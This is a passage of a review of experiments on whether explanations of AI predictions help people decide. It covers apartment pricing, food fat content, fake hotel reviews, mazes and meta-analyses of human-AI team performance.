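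That argument applies to predicting when the model will be wrong, but most forward-prediction tests, like the one in the invented insurance example, score people on how well they predict its output. Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants could predict most correct detections but fewer than half of the errors, so we may learn little from a person's average score about the cases where the model's advice would do harm. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the ability to predict outputs is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for explanations to help people decide. Lage and colleagues and Chandrasekaran and colleagues left the question to future work, and Buçinca and colleagues later tested it directly.

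## Experiments that compared prediction tasks with decisions

To find out whether people who predict a model better also decide better, researchers have to measure both. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version published 2021) did this with apartment prices. Participants guessed what a model would estimate an apartment had sold for, then saw the model's estimate and made their own. The study contains four experiments with 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers in total, and the researchers preregistered their hypotheses for each experiment.

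### One model in four formats

The apartments were on the Upper West Side of Manhattan and had sold between 2013 and 2015. Participants saw eight facts about each one: its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances from the subway and a school. The simpler of two models used only two of these facts:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

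For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the formula gives $1,015,000. That apartment had sold for $925,000.

The other model kept these three numbers and added terms for the remaining six facts. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices, and the researchers chose apartments for which their estimates matched after rounding to the nearest $100,000. The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups saw either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with either its full formula or only its estimates. The fifth had no model. Since everyone with a model received the same advice about the same apartments, differences among these four groups came from the format or from chance.

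Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed the model's estimate, saw the model's actual estimate, rated their confidence in it, and gave their own estimate of the price. Guessing the model's estimate is a forward-prediction task, and estimating the price is a decision that participants were free to make without the model.

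The table gives average results for the ten new apartments with ordinary layouts. The figures come from the 2021 version of the study.

| What people saw | Error in predicting the model | Distance between their own estimate and the model's | Error in estimating the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
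| Eight features, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at predicting the model's estimates (p < 0.001). They could have done even better by working through the formula, which would have put them within $50,000 of the rounded estimate. But their own price estimates were no more accurate than those of people who saw no formula.

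Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but the planned comparison found no significant difference (p = 0.5). In a separate test in the appendix, people who saw either formula strayed slightly further from the model than people who saw neither (p = 0.016), by about $12,000, or 1% of the average price. Following the two-feature model would have reduced people's errors. According to the errors listed in an appendix, the model was off by an average of about $178,000 on these ten apartments, while people who had its help were off by more than $230,000.

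The prediction task identified the worst format, since people who saw the eight-feature formula were worst both at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices. But the formats differed much more on the prediction task, by up to $129,000 in prediction error compared with only $16,000 in price error.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were nearly the same. People with the two-feature formula missed the model's estimate by $12,000, compared with $20,000 to $26,000 for the other formats. Errors in predicting the actual price ranged from $22,000 to $26,000.

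### When the model is badly wrong

The last two of the twelve apartments tested whether people noticed large errors. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment, so the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000. An invented apartment has no true price, but the researchers were confident that the model overpriced it.

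People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated estimate than people who could not (p = 0.003), although the researchers had expected them to notice the problem. On average, people who saw the two-feature formula priced the apartment at $1.48 million, and those who saw the eight-feature formula priced it at $1.38 million. With the formulas hidden, the averages were $1.36 million and $1.25 million. The people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model, but they also stayed closest to its inflated estimate. The experiment with lower prices gave the same result (p < 0.001).

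The other unusual apartment was real. It had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, while the two-feature model estimated $1,190,000. People who saw a formula and people who did not did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's estimate, but those who saw one were further from the actual price. People with any model also did worse on this apartment than people with none.

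For a third experiment, the researchers asked 1,000 new people to price all twelve apartments before telling them that a model existed. Participants then saw the model's estimates and could revise their own. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's estimate − first estimate|

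Someone who starts at $800,000, sees an estimate of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-feature formula and people who had the hidden eight-feature model (p = 0.2). That comparison changes both the number of features and whether the formula is visible. In the appendix's separate analysis of the two, visibility has a significant effect on the weight of advice (p = 0.001), so the planned comparison may have missed this effect.

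In the third experiment, seeing a formula no longer made people worse at correcting the model's large errors, for either unusual apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons. Earlier participants may have anchored on their guess of the model's estimate, which stayed on the screen while they gave their own price. For example, someone who had correctly guessed $1.5 million could still see that number. The formula may also have overloaded earlier participants with numbers, so that they overlooked the odd layout, whereas participants in the third experiment first looked at each apartment without a formula on the screen.

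A fourth experiment tested these ideas on 800 people, all of whom used the two-feature model. Participants were not asked to guess the model's estimate, which removed that anchor. Half the participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million if they saw the formula and $1.32 million if they did not (p < 0.001). With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

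For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the warning reduced the gap from $110,000 to $50,000, and the remaining difference was not significant (p = 0.10). The first result shows that the effect can occur without anchoring on a guess. The effect of the warning is consistent with overload, though nobody measured what participants were looking at.

The study is large, and the team repeated its own main results, but its scope is narrow. All the participants were laypeople who received a flat fee regardless of accuracy, and the models were simple weighted sums. Only three unusual apartments appear in the four experiments, all overpriced for the same reason, so the finding about large errors depends on one flaw in one formula. The finding about ordinary apartments is firmer. A format that greatly improved people's predictions of the model did not improve the prices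 they chose.

### Fat content in 24 plates of food

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared two kinds of explanation and gave the prediction task and the decision task to separate groups of people. Participants in both experiments saw 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly for 75% of the plates.

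The researchers designed both kinds of explanation. Example-based explanations showed four plates that the AI treated as similar to the one in the photograph, and ingredient-based explanations listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Buçinca and colleagues call the first kind inductive, because the reader has to work out a pattern from the examples, and the second deductive, because the reader applies general facts about food to the plate.

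The explanations contained clues to the AI's errors. When the AI misrecognised a plate of churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a participant could see that the photograph did not match the four examples. For another plate, which held apples and beets, the ingredient list named avocado and bacon.

In the prediction experiment, participants saw the photograph, the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. The researchers recruited 200 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 183 who passed two common-sense checks. Each participant saw explanations that used examples for twelve plates and ingredients for the other twelve.

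In the decision experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves. Of 113 people recruited, 102 passed the checks. Eighteen worked alone, 19 saw the AI's answer without an explanation, and 65 saw the answer with explanations, again of one kind for half the plates and the other kind for the rest. The group of 19 is the baseline for measuring what the explanations added to the AI's answer.

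Participants asked to predict the AI's answers were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. They would have scored about 75% by assuming that the AI was always right, since the true fat content was on the screen. When the AI's explanations were wrong, they predicted its answer correctly 40% of the time with examples and 41% of the time with ingredients.

The results for explanations were more favourable in the decision experiment. People working alone were right 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Those who saw the AI's answer were right 68% of the time, and those who also saw explanations were right 74% (p = 0.02).

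The evidence for this gain is weaker than the p-value suggests. The statistical test treats the two groups' 2,016 answers as independent, but they came from 84 people, 19 of whom were in the group without explanations. If some people are consistently better at judging food, a few good judges in one group could produce part of the difference. The people with explanations also did not beat the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

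Accuracy differed between the two kinds of explanation mainly when the AI was wrong. In those cases, people who saw examples gave the right answer 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw ingredients (p = 0.01). When the AI was right, people who saw ingredients did slightly better, 81% to 78%, but the difference was not significant. The AI was right on three plates in four, so these figures work out to about 74% overall for examples and 73% for ingredients. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

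This comparison is more reliable than the one with the group of 19, because the same 65 people saw both kinds of explanation and the test counts people instead of answers. It is still based on few cases. The six errors were split evenly between the two halves of the session, so each participant saw three wrong answers with each kind of explanation, for 195 decisions per kind.

### What reversed between the tasks

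| Measure | Predicting the AI (183 people) | Deciding with the AI (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Examples 3.55, ingredients 3.40 (p = 0.02) | Examples 3.44, ingredients 3.68 (p = 0.01) |
| Which AI people trusted more | 58% chose examples (p = 0.04) | 65% chose ingredients (p = 0.02) |
| Which AI people preferred | 62% chose examples (p = 0.001) | 63% chose ingredients (p = 0.05) |
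| Accuracy over all plates | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Examples 40%, ingredients 41% | Examples 63%, ingredients 48% (p = 0.01) |

Participants who predicted the AI's output trusted and preferred example-based explanations, while those who made decisions with its help trusted and preferred ingredient-based ones. Participants predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation, but when they had to decide, they corrected more of its mistakes with examples. The prediction experiment alone would have missed that advantage. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast in performance was "less pronounced" than the contrast in trust and preference.

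In their abstract, they state more broadly that proxy tasks did not predict the results of actual decision tasks. Later papers often cite the study for a more specific claim, that accuracy in predicting an AI does not forecast accuracy in deciding with it. The study cannot establish this because it compared only two kinds of explanation, and their prediction scores were equal. Testing the claim would require several explanations with different prediction scores, to see whether decision scores vary with them. The two explanations also had about equal overall decision scores, so the prediction task gave the right answer for overall accuracy. The study cannot show whether individuals who predict well also decide well, since the two tasks had different participants.

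Buçinca and colleagues report that they ran both experiments again with an almost identical setup and that the same main results were significant. They give no figures for the second run. This makes chance an unlikely explanation for the reversal but leaves open which difference between the tasks caused it, because there were several:

- People who predicted the AI earned $2 for about 7 minutes of work. People who decided earned $5 for about 10 minutes.
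- The researchers recruited the two samples separately instead of assigning one pool of people to the tasks at random.
- Only the people predicting the AI saw the true fat content, so only they could compare each explanation with the facts.
- Only the people deciding saw the AI's answer, and the wording of their explanations repeated it.
- The people predicting the AI had never used it to judge food. They answered a hypothetical question about which AI they would prefer if they had to.

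Knowing a plate's true fat content could greatly affect participants' trust in the AI. Those who know that a plate is low in fat can tell that a list with bacon on it is mistaken, while those who don't may take the same list as a sign that the AI has analyzed the plate carefully.

### Forced attention

Buçinca and colleagues favour the explanation that people avoid mental effort when they can. Someone who has to predict an AI's answer must study its explanation, but someone who has to judge a plate of food can accept the AI's answer and ignore the reasons. Proxy tasks may therefore measure how well an explanation works for people who are paying attention, which people making real decisions may not be.

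This could account for the reversal if the two kinds of explanation require different amounts of effort. In the prediction experiment, participants rated ingredient lists as more demanding, at 2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale, and 61% said that the AI with ingredients required more thinking. (The paper reports p = 0.0006 for the ratings, but its F statistic of 7.75 corresponds to about 0.006.) These participants had to work through the explanations, and they preferred the easier kind. The researchers suspect that people in the decision experiment found the ingredient lists too demanding, skipped them and relied on the AI's answer, which would explain why they caught fewer errors. They may also have taken the more demanding lists as a sign of a more competent AI.

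The decision experiment did not test these steps directly. Its participants did not rate mental effort, and the researchers did not measure whether they read the explanations.

Some support comes from an in-person study in which 11 people, mostly graduate students, thought aloud while doing the decision task. Eight preferred examples to ingredients, nine said they trusted examples more, and ten found them easier to understand. Their opinions resemble those of the people who had predicted the AI's output, although online participants who did the same decision task had favoured ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking through a decision forces people to think about the explanation, much as a prediction task does.

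The change in preference is probably not due to chance. If 37% of people doing this task prefer examples, as in the online experiment, at least eight of 11 would do so in only about 2% of samples. But graduate students in a lab may differ from online workers in other ways, and the study did not include a group that did the task in silence.

Participants in the same sessions said that examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often when they saw examples, which is harder to fit with the account. Some did not notice that the plate differed from the four examples, and others thought it was close enough. The online participants had shown the opposite pattern. Thinking aloud therefore reproduced the opinions of people who predicted the AI, but it did not help the participants use examples to catch mistakes.

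The apartment experiments suggest that what people pay attention to also matters. In the two experiments that asked people to guess the model's prediction, everyone had to think about the model before pricing an apartment, yet people who saw its formula were still worse at catching its biggest mistake. The disadvantage disappeared when people had to price the apartments themselves before they saw the model. It also disappeared, at least for the 726-square-foot apartment, when people were warned to look at the apartment's layout. An explanation can help only if people pay attention to it, but doing so can also make them pay less attention to the case they are judging.

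### Ratings and performance

Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether people's opinions of an explanation predict how well they decide with it. In the decision experiment, 68% of participants found the AI more helpful when it explained its recommendations with ingredients, and most trusted and preferred that version, but participants corrected more of the AI's errors when it gave examples. Their ratings of how well they understood the AI's recommendations did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation (p = 0.51).

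In this experiment, people who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its answer, found it more helpful, and felt that they understood it better. They were also more accurate. Ratings were therefore a good guide to whether explanations helped, but not to which explanation better exposed errors. Developers often face the second question, because they have already decided to include an explanation and have to choose a design.

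In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula reported more confidence in the model's estimates than people who had the hidden eight-feature model, by 0.25 on a five-point scale (p < 0.001), but they did not follow the estimates more closely. When the experiment was repeated with lower prices, the difference in confidence was not significant (p = 0.30). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call the original difference small. It shows that people can feel more confident in a model without using it more, but it is weak evidence that stated confidence misleads researchers.

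Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people's opinions were a poor guide to performance. In one, participants who were more confident in their own performance tended to do worse. In another, people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when they revealed the bias. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated explanations highly were better at predicting a model. For these reasons, Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings to complement measures of performance, not to replace them. Ratings still matter for adoption. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that people could gain a lot if liking a simple model made them more willing to use it, because participants estimated prices far better with any model than with none.

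### Neither necessary nor sufficient

The two studies complement each other. With apartments, one format made people much better at predicting the model and no better at pricing. With food, examples helped people catch more of the AI's errors without making them better at predicting it. Both results fit Amarasinghe and colleagues' view that predicting a model is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding well with it. The argument for that view has four premises:

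1. A prediction test scores people against the model's output, which conflicts with the truth wherever the model is wrong.
2. In a typical decision, the model's output is already on the screen, so the person does not have to predict it.
3. To do better than the model, a person has to reject some of its wrong outputs and accept most of its right ones.
4. A person can often recognise a wrong output from knowledge of the case that the model lacks, without knowing how the model works.

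The first two premises imply that predicting a model's output well is not enough to make good decisions. A buyer who has memorised the two-feature formula can calculate the model's exact estimate for the apartment with three bathrooms. But if she doesn't know how much a third bathroom adds to the value of a one-bedroom apartment, she will offer $1.5 million and pay far too much.

The last two premises imply that predicting a model well is not necessary for making good decisions with it. For example, an appraiser might use software with hundreds of inputs that she never sees, and her guesses of its estimates might be off by $200,000 on average. On ten apartments, the software is off by $50,000 for eight and by $400,000 for two in a building with flood damage that is missing from its data. The appraiser has visited the building, so she corrects those two estimates to within $100,000 of the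 true price and accepts the other eight. The software's average error is $120,000 and hers is at most $60,000, although she would fail a test of predicting the software's estimates.

Decision researchers call the appraiser's situation the "broken leg problem". A model may predict very well who will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that someone has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that their participants with the two-feature model were in a similar position because they could see six facts that the model did not use.

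Knowing how a model works can also reveal where it will fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the formula that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and they say this kind of analysis would have been harder with a hidden model. But they were looking for faults and knew what a sensible price would be, while their participants were pricing one apartment after another. Understanding a model can therefore be useful, but it has to be combined with knowledge of the case before it can improve a decision.

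Another limit is that a factor can predict an outcome well without being necessary or sufficient for it. Smoking strongly predicts lung cancer, for example, though some smokers never develop it and some nonsmokers do. Prediction scores could likewise help in choosing between explanations, even though accurate prediction is neither necessary nor sufficient for good decisions.

The existing data cannot rule this out. Across the four formats in the first apartment experiment, average errors in predicting the model and in estimating prices have a correlation of about 0.63. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the visible eight-feature formula, which had the largest errors on both tasks. With only four formats, a correlation has to reach 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, though 0.63 would be just about enough with ten. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test at least ten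 explanations of the same AI on the same cases, randomly assign people to predict or to decide, and score decisions separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong.

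## Decision experiments with lay participants

Researchers can also drop the prediction task and score only decisions, as several teams have done with online workers since 2018. The results depend heavily on how good the AI is compared with the people using it.

### An AI much better than its users

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fakes written by other Turk workers. A model that adds up a weight for each word was right on 87% of the 320 test reviews. Each condition had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews and earned 5 cents per review plus 2 cents for every correct answer.

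| What workers saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The label and a heat map of the ten words with the largest weights | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the model is right about 87% of the time | 74.6% |

Adding the heat map to the label raised participants' accuracy by 10.6 points, a large incremental effect for this field. But a single sentence about the model's accuracy, with no explanation, raised participants' accuracy by 12.7 points.

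Workers who saw the model's label and the heat map agreed with the model on 78.7% of the reviews. Given their accuracy and the model's, this implies that they accepted about 79% of its correct labels and 74% of its wrong ones. Lai and Tan did not find a significant difference between these two rates. The heat map seems to have made workers more willing to accept any label, which helps when 87% of the labels are right.

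Two further conditions support this reading. A placebo heat map that shaded random words also raised agreement significantly over the label alone, to 73.4%. The real heat map raised agreement more than the placebo (p < 0.001), so the choice of words had some effect, but part of the gain came from the format. Lai and Tan also told some workers, falsely, that the model was right only 50% of the time. These workers still followed the model more and scored higher than workers told nothing about its accuracy. The effect largely disappeared when the statement added that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times".

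Heat maps without the label helped only slightly. Lai and Tan suspected that this gain came from the three training examples. One worker had noticed that the fake example used "my" and "I" often, and looked for the same words in later reviews.

### An AI about as accurate as its users

If the AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow its advice more often will raise their scores. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing cases on which the AI and unassisted people were about equally accurate. In two tasks, one with beer reviews and one with book reviews, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each task, while people in pilot tests were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. The third task used 20 logical-reasoning questions from a preparation book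 for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), on which the AI scored 65% and people scored 67%.

The researchers recruited 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers, with about 100 in each condition. On the reviews they paid bonuses for scoring above 90% and above 95%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI. All participants who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and most also saw one of several explanations:

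- LIME highlighted the words in a review that favoured the AI's answer.
- A second version highlighted the words for both answers.
- An "adaptive" version highlighted both sides only when the AI's confidence was low.
- For comparison, one of the researchers chose highlights for the adaptive version by hand.

No automatic method produced reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers condensed the book's explanations of the right answers and wrote arguments for the wrong ones.

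In all three tasks, people with the AI's help scored higher than both unassisted people and the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. None of the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues had compared showed such complementary performance.

The explanations did not increase the gain. Accuracy on the beer reviews was 88% with LIME's highlights for the AI's answer (p = 0.24), and the differences were also not significant for book reviews (p = 0.22) and LSAT questions (p = 0.64). The study was large enough to estimate the effect fairly precisely. The 95% interval for the explanation's effect on the beer reviews, calculated from the group sizes and the spread of scores, runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about half a point.

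The small overall difference combined two larger, opposing ones. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude in their abstract that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation "regardless of its correctness". The book reviews were an exception, because explanations raised accuracy on the AI's errors by 5 points. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, and the researchers suggest that participants noticed obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

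Showing the AI's confidence may also have left explanations with little to add. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 on which it was less confident, so people could already tell from the confidence figure where to be careful. The adaptive explanations made people disagree more often with an unsure AI, but this helps only if they can then find the right answer, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

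Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had found the same obstacle in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Their participants saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each fact, the screen also showed how many in ten people who shared it earned more than $50,000. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's information and chose between the two answers. They judged 40 cases, earning 5 cents for each correct choice and losing 2 cents for each wrong one.

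In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants saw the AI's confidence. They switched to the AI's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, as designers hope, but their final accuracy did not improve. People were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, even when it was unsure.

In the second experiment, participants saw bars showing how much each fact had raised or lowered the model's output, calculated as Shapley values. The bars had no detectable effect on how often people switched to the AI's answer (p = 0.66 against a baseline without explanations) or on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people checked whether the top feature seemed sensible. In principle, a reader could spot a low-confidence prediction because its positive and negative bars nearly cancel out, but "marital status" looks like a good reason whatever the model's confidence.

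This result is weak evidence because only nine people saw the explanations. Zhang and colleagues recruited them separately and compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment. Comparing two groups of nine gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.4 times the typical spread between individuals, which would be a very large effect. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites the study as showing that explanations of single outputs have no noticeable effect on trust calibration (how well people's trust matches the AI's reliability), but nine people are too few to establish that.

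Participants' knowledge of the subject also matters. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared four common kinds of explanation on two tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and what kind of forest covers a piece of land. Participants felt they knew much more about the first task. The effects of the explanations differed greatly between the tasks. On the forest task, many of the explanations failed to improve people's understanding of the model, their awareness of its uncertainty or the calibration of their trust. On the reoffending task, showing how much each feature had contributed did better on these measures. But the tasks differ in more than familiarity, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of knowledge.

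### Whether people can check the answer

Explanations often fail to help, and *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is because they are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify that the AI's answer is correct. An accurate account of the model's reasoning may not do this. For example, an explanation could correctly show that a bank's model predicts a default because of a missed payment, but the loan officer still cannot tell whether the applicant will default. Fok and Weld add that for most tasks, no method of explanation makes verification easy.

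They also distinguish two ways to judge a person's reliance on an AI. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted a correct answer or rejected a wrong one. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if accepting the answer was the better bet at the time. For example, someone who cannot tell real hotel reviews from fake ones follows a good strategy by accepting the answers of a model that is right 87% of the time, even though each wrong answer they accept is an outcome-graded mistake.

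Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the related idea that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, many people will accept the answer without doing either. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when the problem is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

In experiments with mazes, participants recruited on the online platform Prolific had to say which of four exits was the true one. A simulated AI suggested the right exit for exactly 80% of the mazes. Its explanation was a highlighted route from the start to the suggested exit, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. Checking whether a drawn route crosses a wall is much easier than finding a way through a large maze.

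The first study had 340 participants, half of whom saw the highlighted route. Among people who saw only the suggested exit, overreliance was higher in the medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in the easy ones (10 by 10). The explanation made no difference to overreliance in either size but reduced it in the hard mazes (50 by 50). In an exploratory analysis, it also raised accuracy in the hard mazes. Based on their theory, the researchers had preregistered a prediction that explanations would help in the medium mazes as well.

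In further studies, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to use. A highlighted line, for example, takes less effort to check than written directions such as "left, up, right". Overreliance also fell when correct answers earned more money. In a final study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

The table compares these results with Fok and Weld's theory.

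| Task | What the explanation let people check | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | Nothing: heavily weighted words do not show who wrote the review | Accuracy rose by 10.6 points, but people accepted about 74% of wrong labels |
| Income (Zhang and colleagues) | Nothing: the bars do not show what the person earned | None detected among nine people |
| Beer and book reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | Little that reading the short review would not show | No overall gain; people caught fewer AI errors on beers and more on books |
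| LSAT questions (Bansal and colleagues) | The reasoning, but only with effort comparable to answering the question | No overall gain; people caught fewer AI errors |
| Hard mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | The whole answer: a wrong route crosses a wall | Less overreliance and higher accuracy |
| Easy and medium mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | The whole answer | No difference in overreliance |

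The theory fits the pattern well if "useful" means helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, but not if it means raising accuracy, since the heat maps in the hotel-review experiment did that without letting anyone verify a label. The smaller mazes also show that checking an answer with the explanation has to take much less work than solving the problem alone. The fat-content experiment by Buçinca and colleagues partly fits as well, because people caught more of the AI's errors when they could compare the plate with the AI's four examples.

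People may not check an AI's reasoning even when they can. Bansal and colleagues coded participants' written accounts of how they had used the AI. Only 17 people, about 5% of those who had seen explanations, said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. Some used the highlights to read faster.

The main weakness of this evidence is that, for most of the experiments, what people could verify was judged only after the results were known. A fairer test would measure in advance how long people take to solve each problem and how long they take to check an explained answer, then predict where explanations will help. The maze experiments come closest to this, but mazes are unusually favourable to the theory. Only one exit is correct, so any route to another exit must visibly break a rule, whereas a wrong prediction about a borrower can come with sensible reasons.

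### What the meta-analyses pool

The usual source for the claim that explanations do not help on average is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. One experiment can produce several effect sizes. For example, comparing five versions of an AI system with one group of unassisted people produces five effect sizes that share that group. Vaccaro and colleagues allow for this overlap in their statistical model. They list 142 of the effect sizes (38%) as coming from systems with explanations. Later papers differ on the size of the meta-analysis. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes the 370 effect sizes as 370 studies, of which roughly half provided explanations.

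| Systems | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Without explanations | 228 | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| All | 370 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |

The figures are values of Hedges' g with 95% intervals. Some of the p-values printed beside them do not match the intervals, so the intervals are the better guide. For example, p = 0.212 appears beside the interval from −0.43 to −0.06, which excludes zero.

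Each row compares a human-AI team with a person or an AI working alone, so none of these numbers is the pooled effect of adding an explanation. Subtracting the second row from the first gives a difference of −0.03 in the gain over people alone. If the two groups of results were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would be about −0.20 to 0.14. In the beer-review task, a g of 0.14 corresponds to roughly one percentage point of accuracy. But some experiments contribute to both rows, and the studies that used explanations may have chosen harder tasks, so this is only a rough estimate of the effect.

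The results also vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues report I², the share of the variation between results that is not due to chance in sampling participants, as 93.8% for the gain over people alone and 97.7% for the comparison with the better of the two. They estimate the variance of the true gain over people alone at 0.40, so a new system's true gain could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.6 and 1.9, even if we ignore the uncertainty in the average. An average explanation effect close to zero could therefore hide large benefits in some settings and large harms in others.

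Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations and confidence, and more to which partner is better alone, the type of task and how people and AI divide the work. Their strongest result supports the advice about which partner is better alone. Where people alone were better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Bansal and colleagues' experiments suggest that the average effects of explanations are small partly because gains on correct outputs cancel losses on wrong ones. But a null result across different experiments is weak grounds for abandoning explanations, especially since Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to test whether explanations work better with some kinds of AI than others.

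The estimated gain over people alone may also be too high. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in that comparison, meaning that experiments in which AI helped people may have been more likely to be published. They found no such signs in the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone.

An earlier paper, *A meta-analysis of the utility of explainable AI in human-AI decision-making* (Schemmer et al., 2022), more directly tested the effect of adding explanations to AI predictions. It found no such effect, although people performed better with explained AI than on their own.

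### Pay, stakes and planted errors

The experiments in this section measured real choices, but those choices had small consequences for participants. On average, Bansal and colleagues paid their review participants $3.35 for 13 minutes, and Zhang and colleagues paid $4.16 for half an hour. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid most of their participants a flat $4, whether or not they solved the mazes. They also found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when accuracy earned more money, which suggests that low stakes increase overreliance. Professionals have more to lose from a mistake, but they may also be busier, so these experiments do not show how much professionals would rely on an AI.

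The experimenters also set the AI's error rate. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included more cases on which their model was unsure, which lowered its accuracy from about 84% on ordinary cases to 75% in the experiment. Bansal and colleagues removed reviews with unclear answers and chose the rest so that the AI made equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. Vasconcelos and colleagues made the AI wrong on six of the 30 test mazes in the easy and medium conditions. Users of an AI that errs on one case in 200 might stop checking its answers, and an experiment in which the AI errs on one case in five cannot detect this. For 65 of the 370 effect sizes in the meta-analysis, the researchers simulated the AI instead of using a real model.

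Experiments can also give participants feedback that decision-makers may lack in practice. Bansal and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, told participants after every case whether they had been right, which helped people learn when to trust the AI. A loan officer who refuses an applicant, by contrast, never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

Zhang and colleagues describe their study as human-grounded evaluation, because laypeople stood in for experts. An experienced loan officer might notice a missing fact that no online worker would know to look for. But the officer might accept a wrong output more readily because the explanation gives the same reasons loan officers use.

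## Tests with professionals doing their own work

Loan officers, doctors and fraud analysts may use an explanation differently from online workers, and only experiments with these professionals can show whether they do. There are few such experiments, which form the application-grounded level of the 2017 taxonomy.

### Anaesthetists and low blood oxygen

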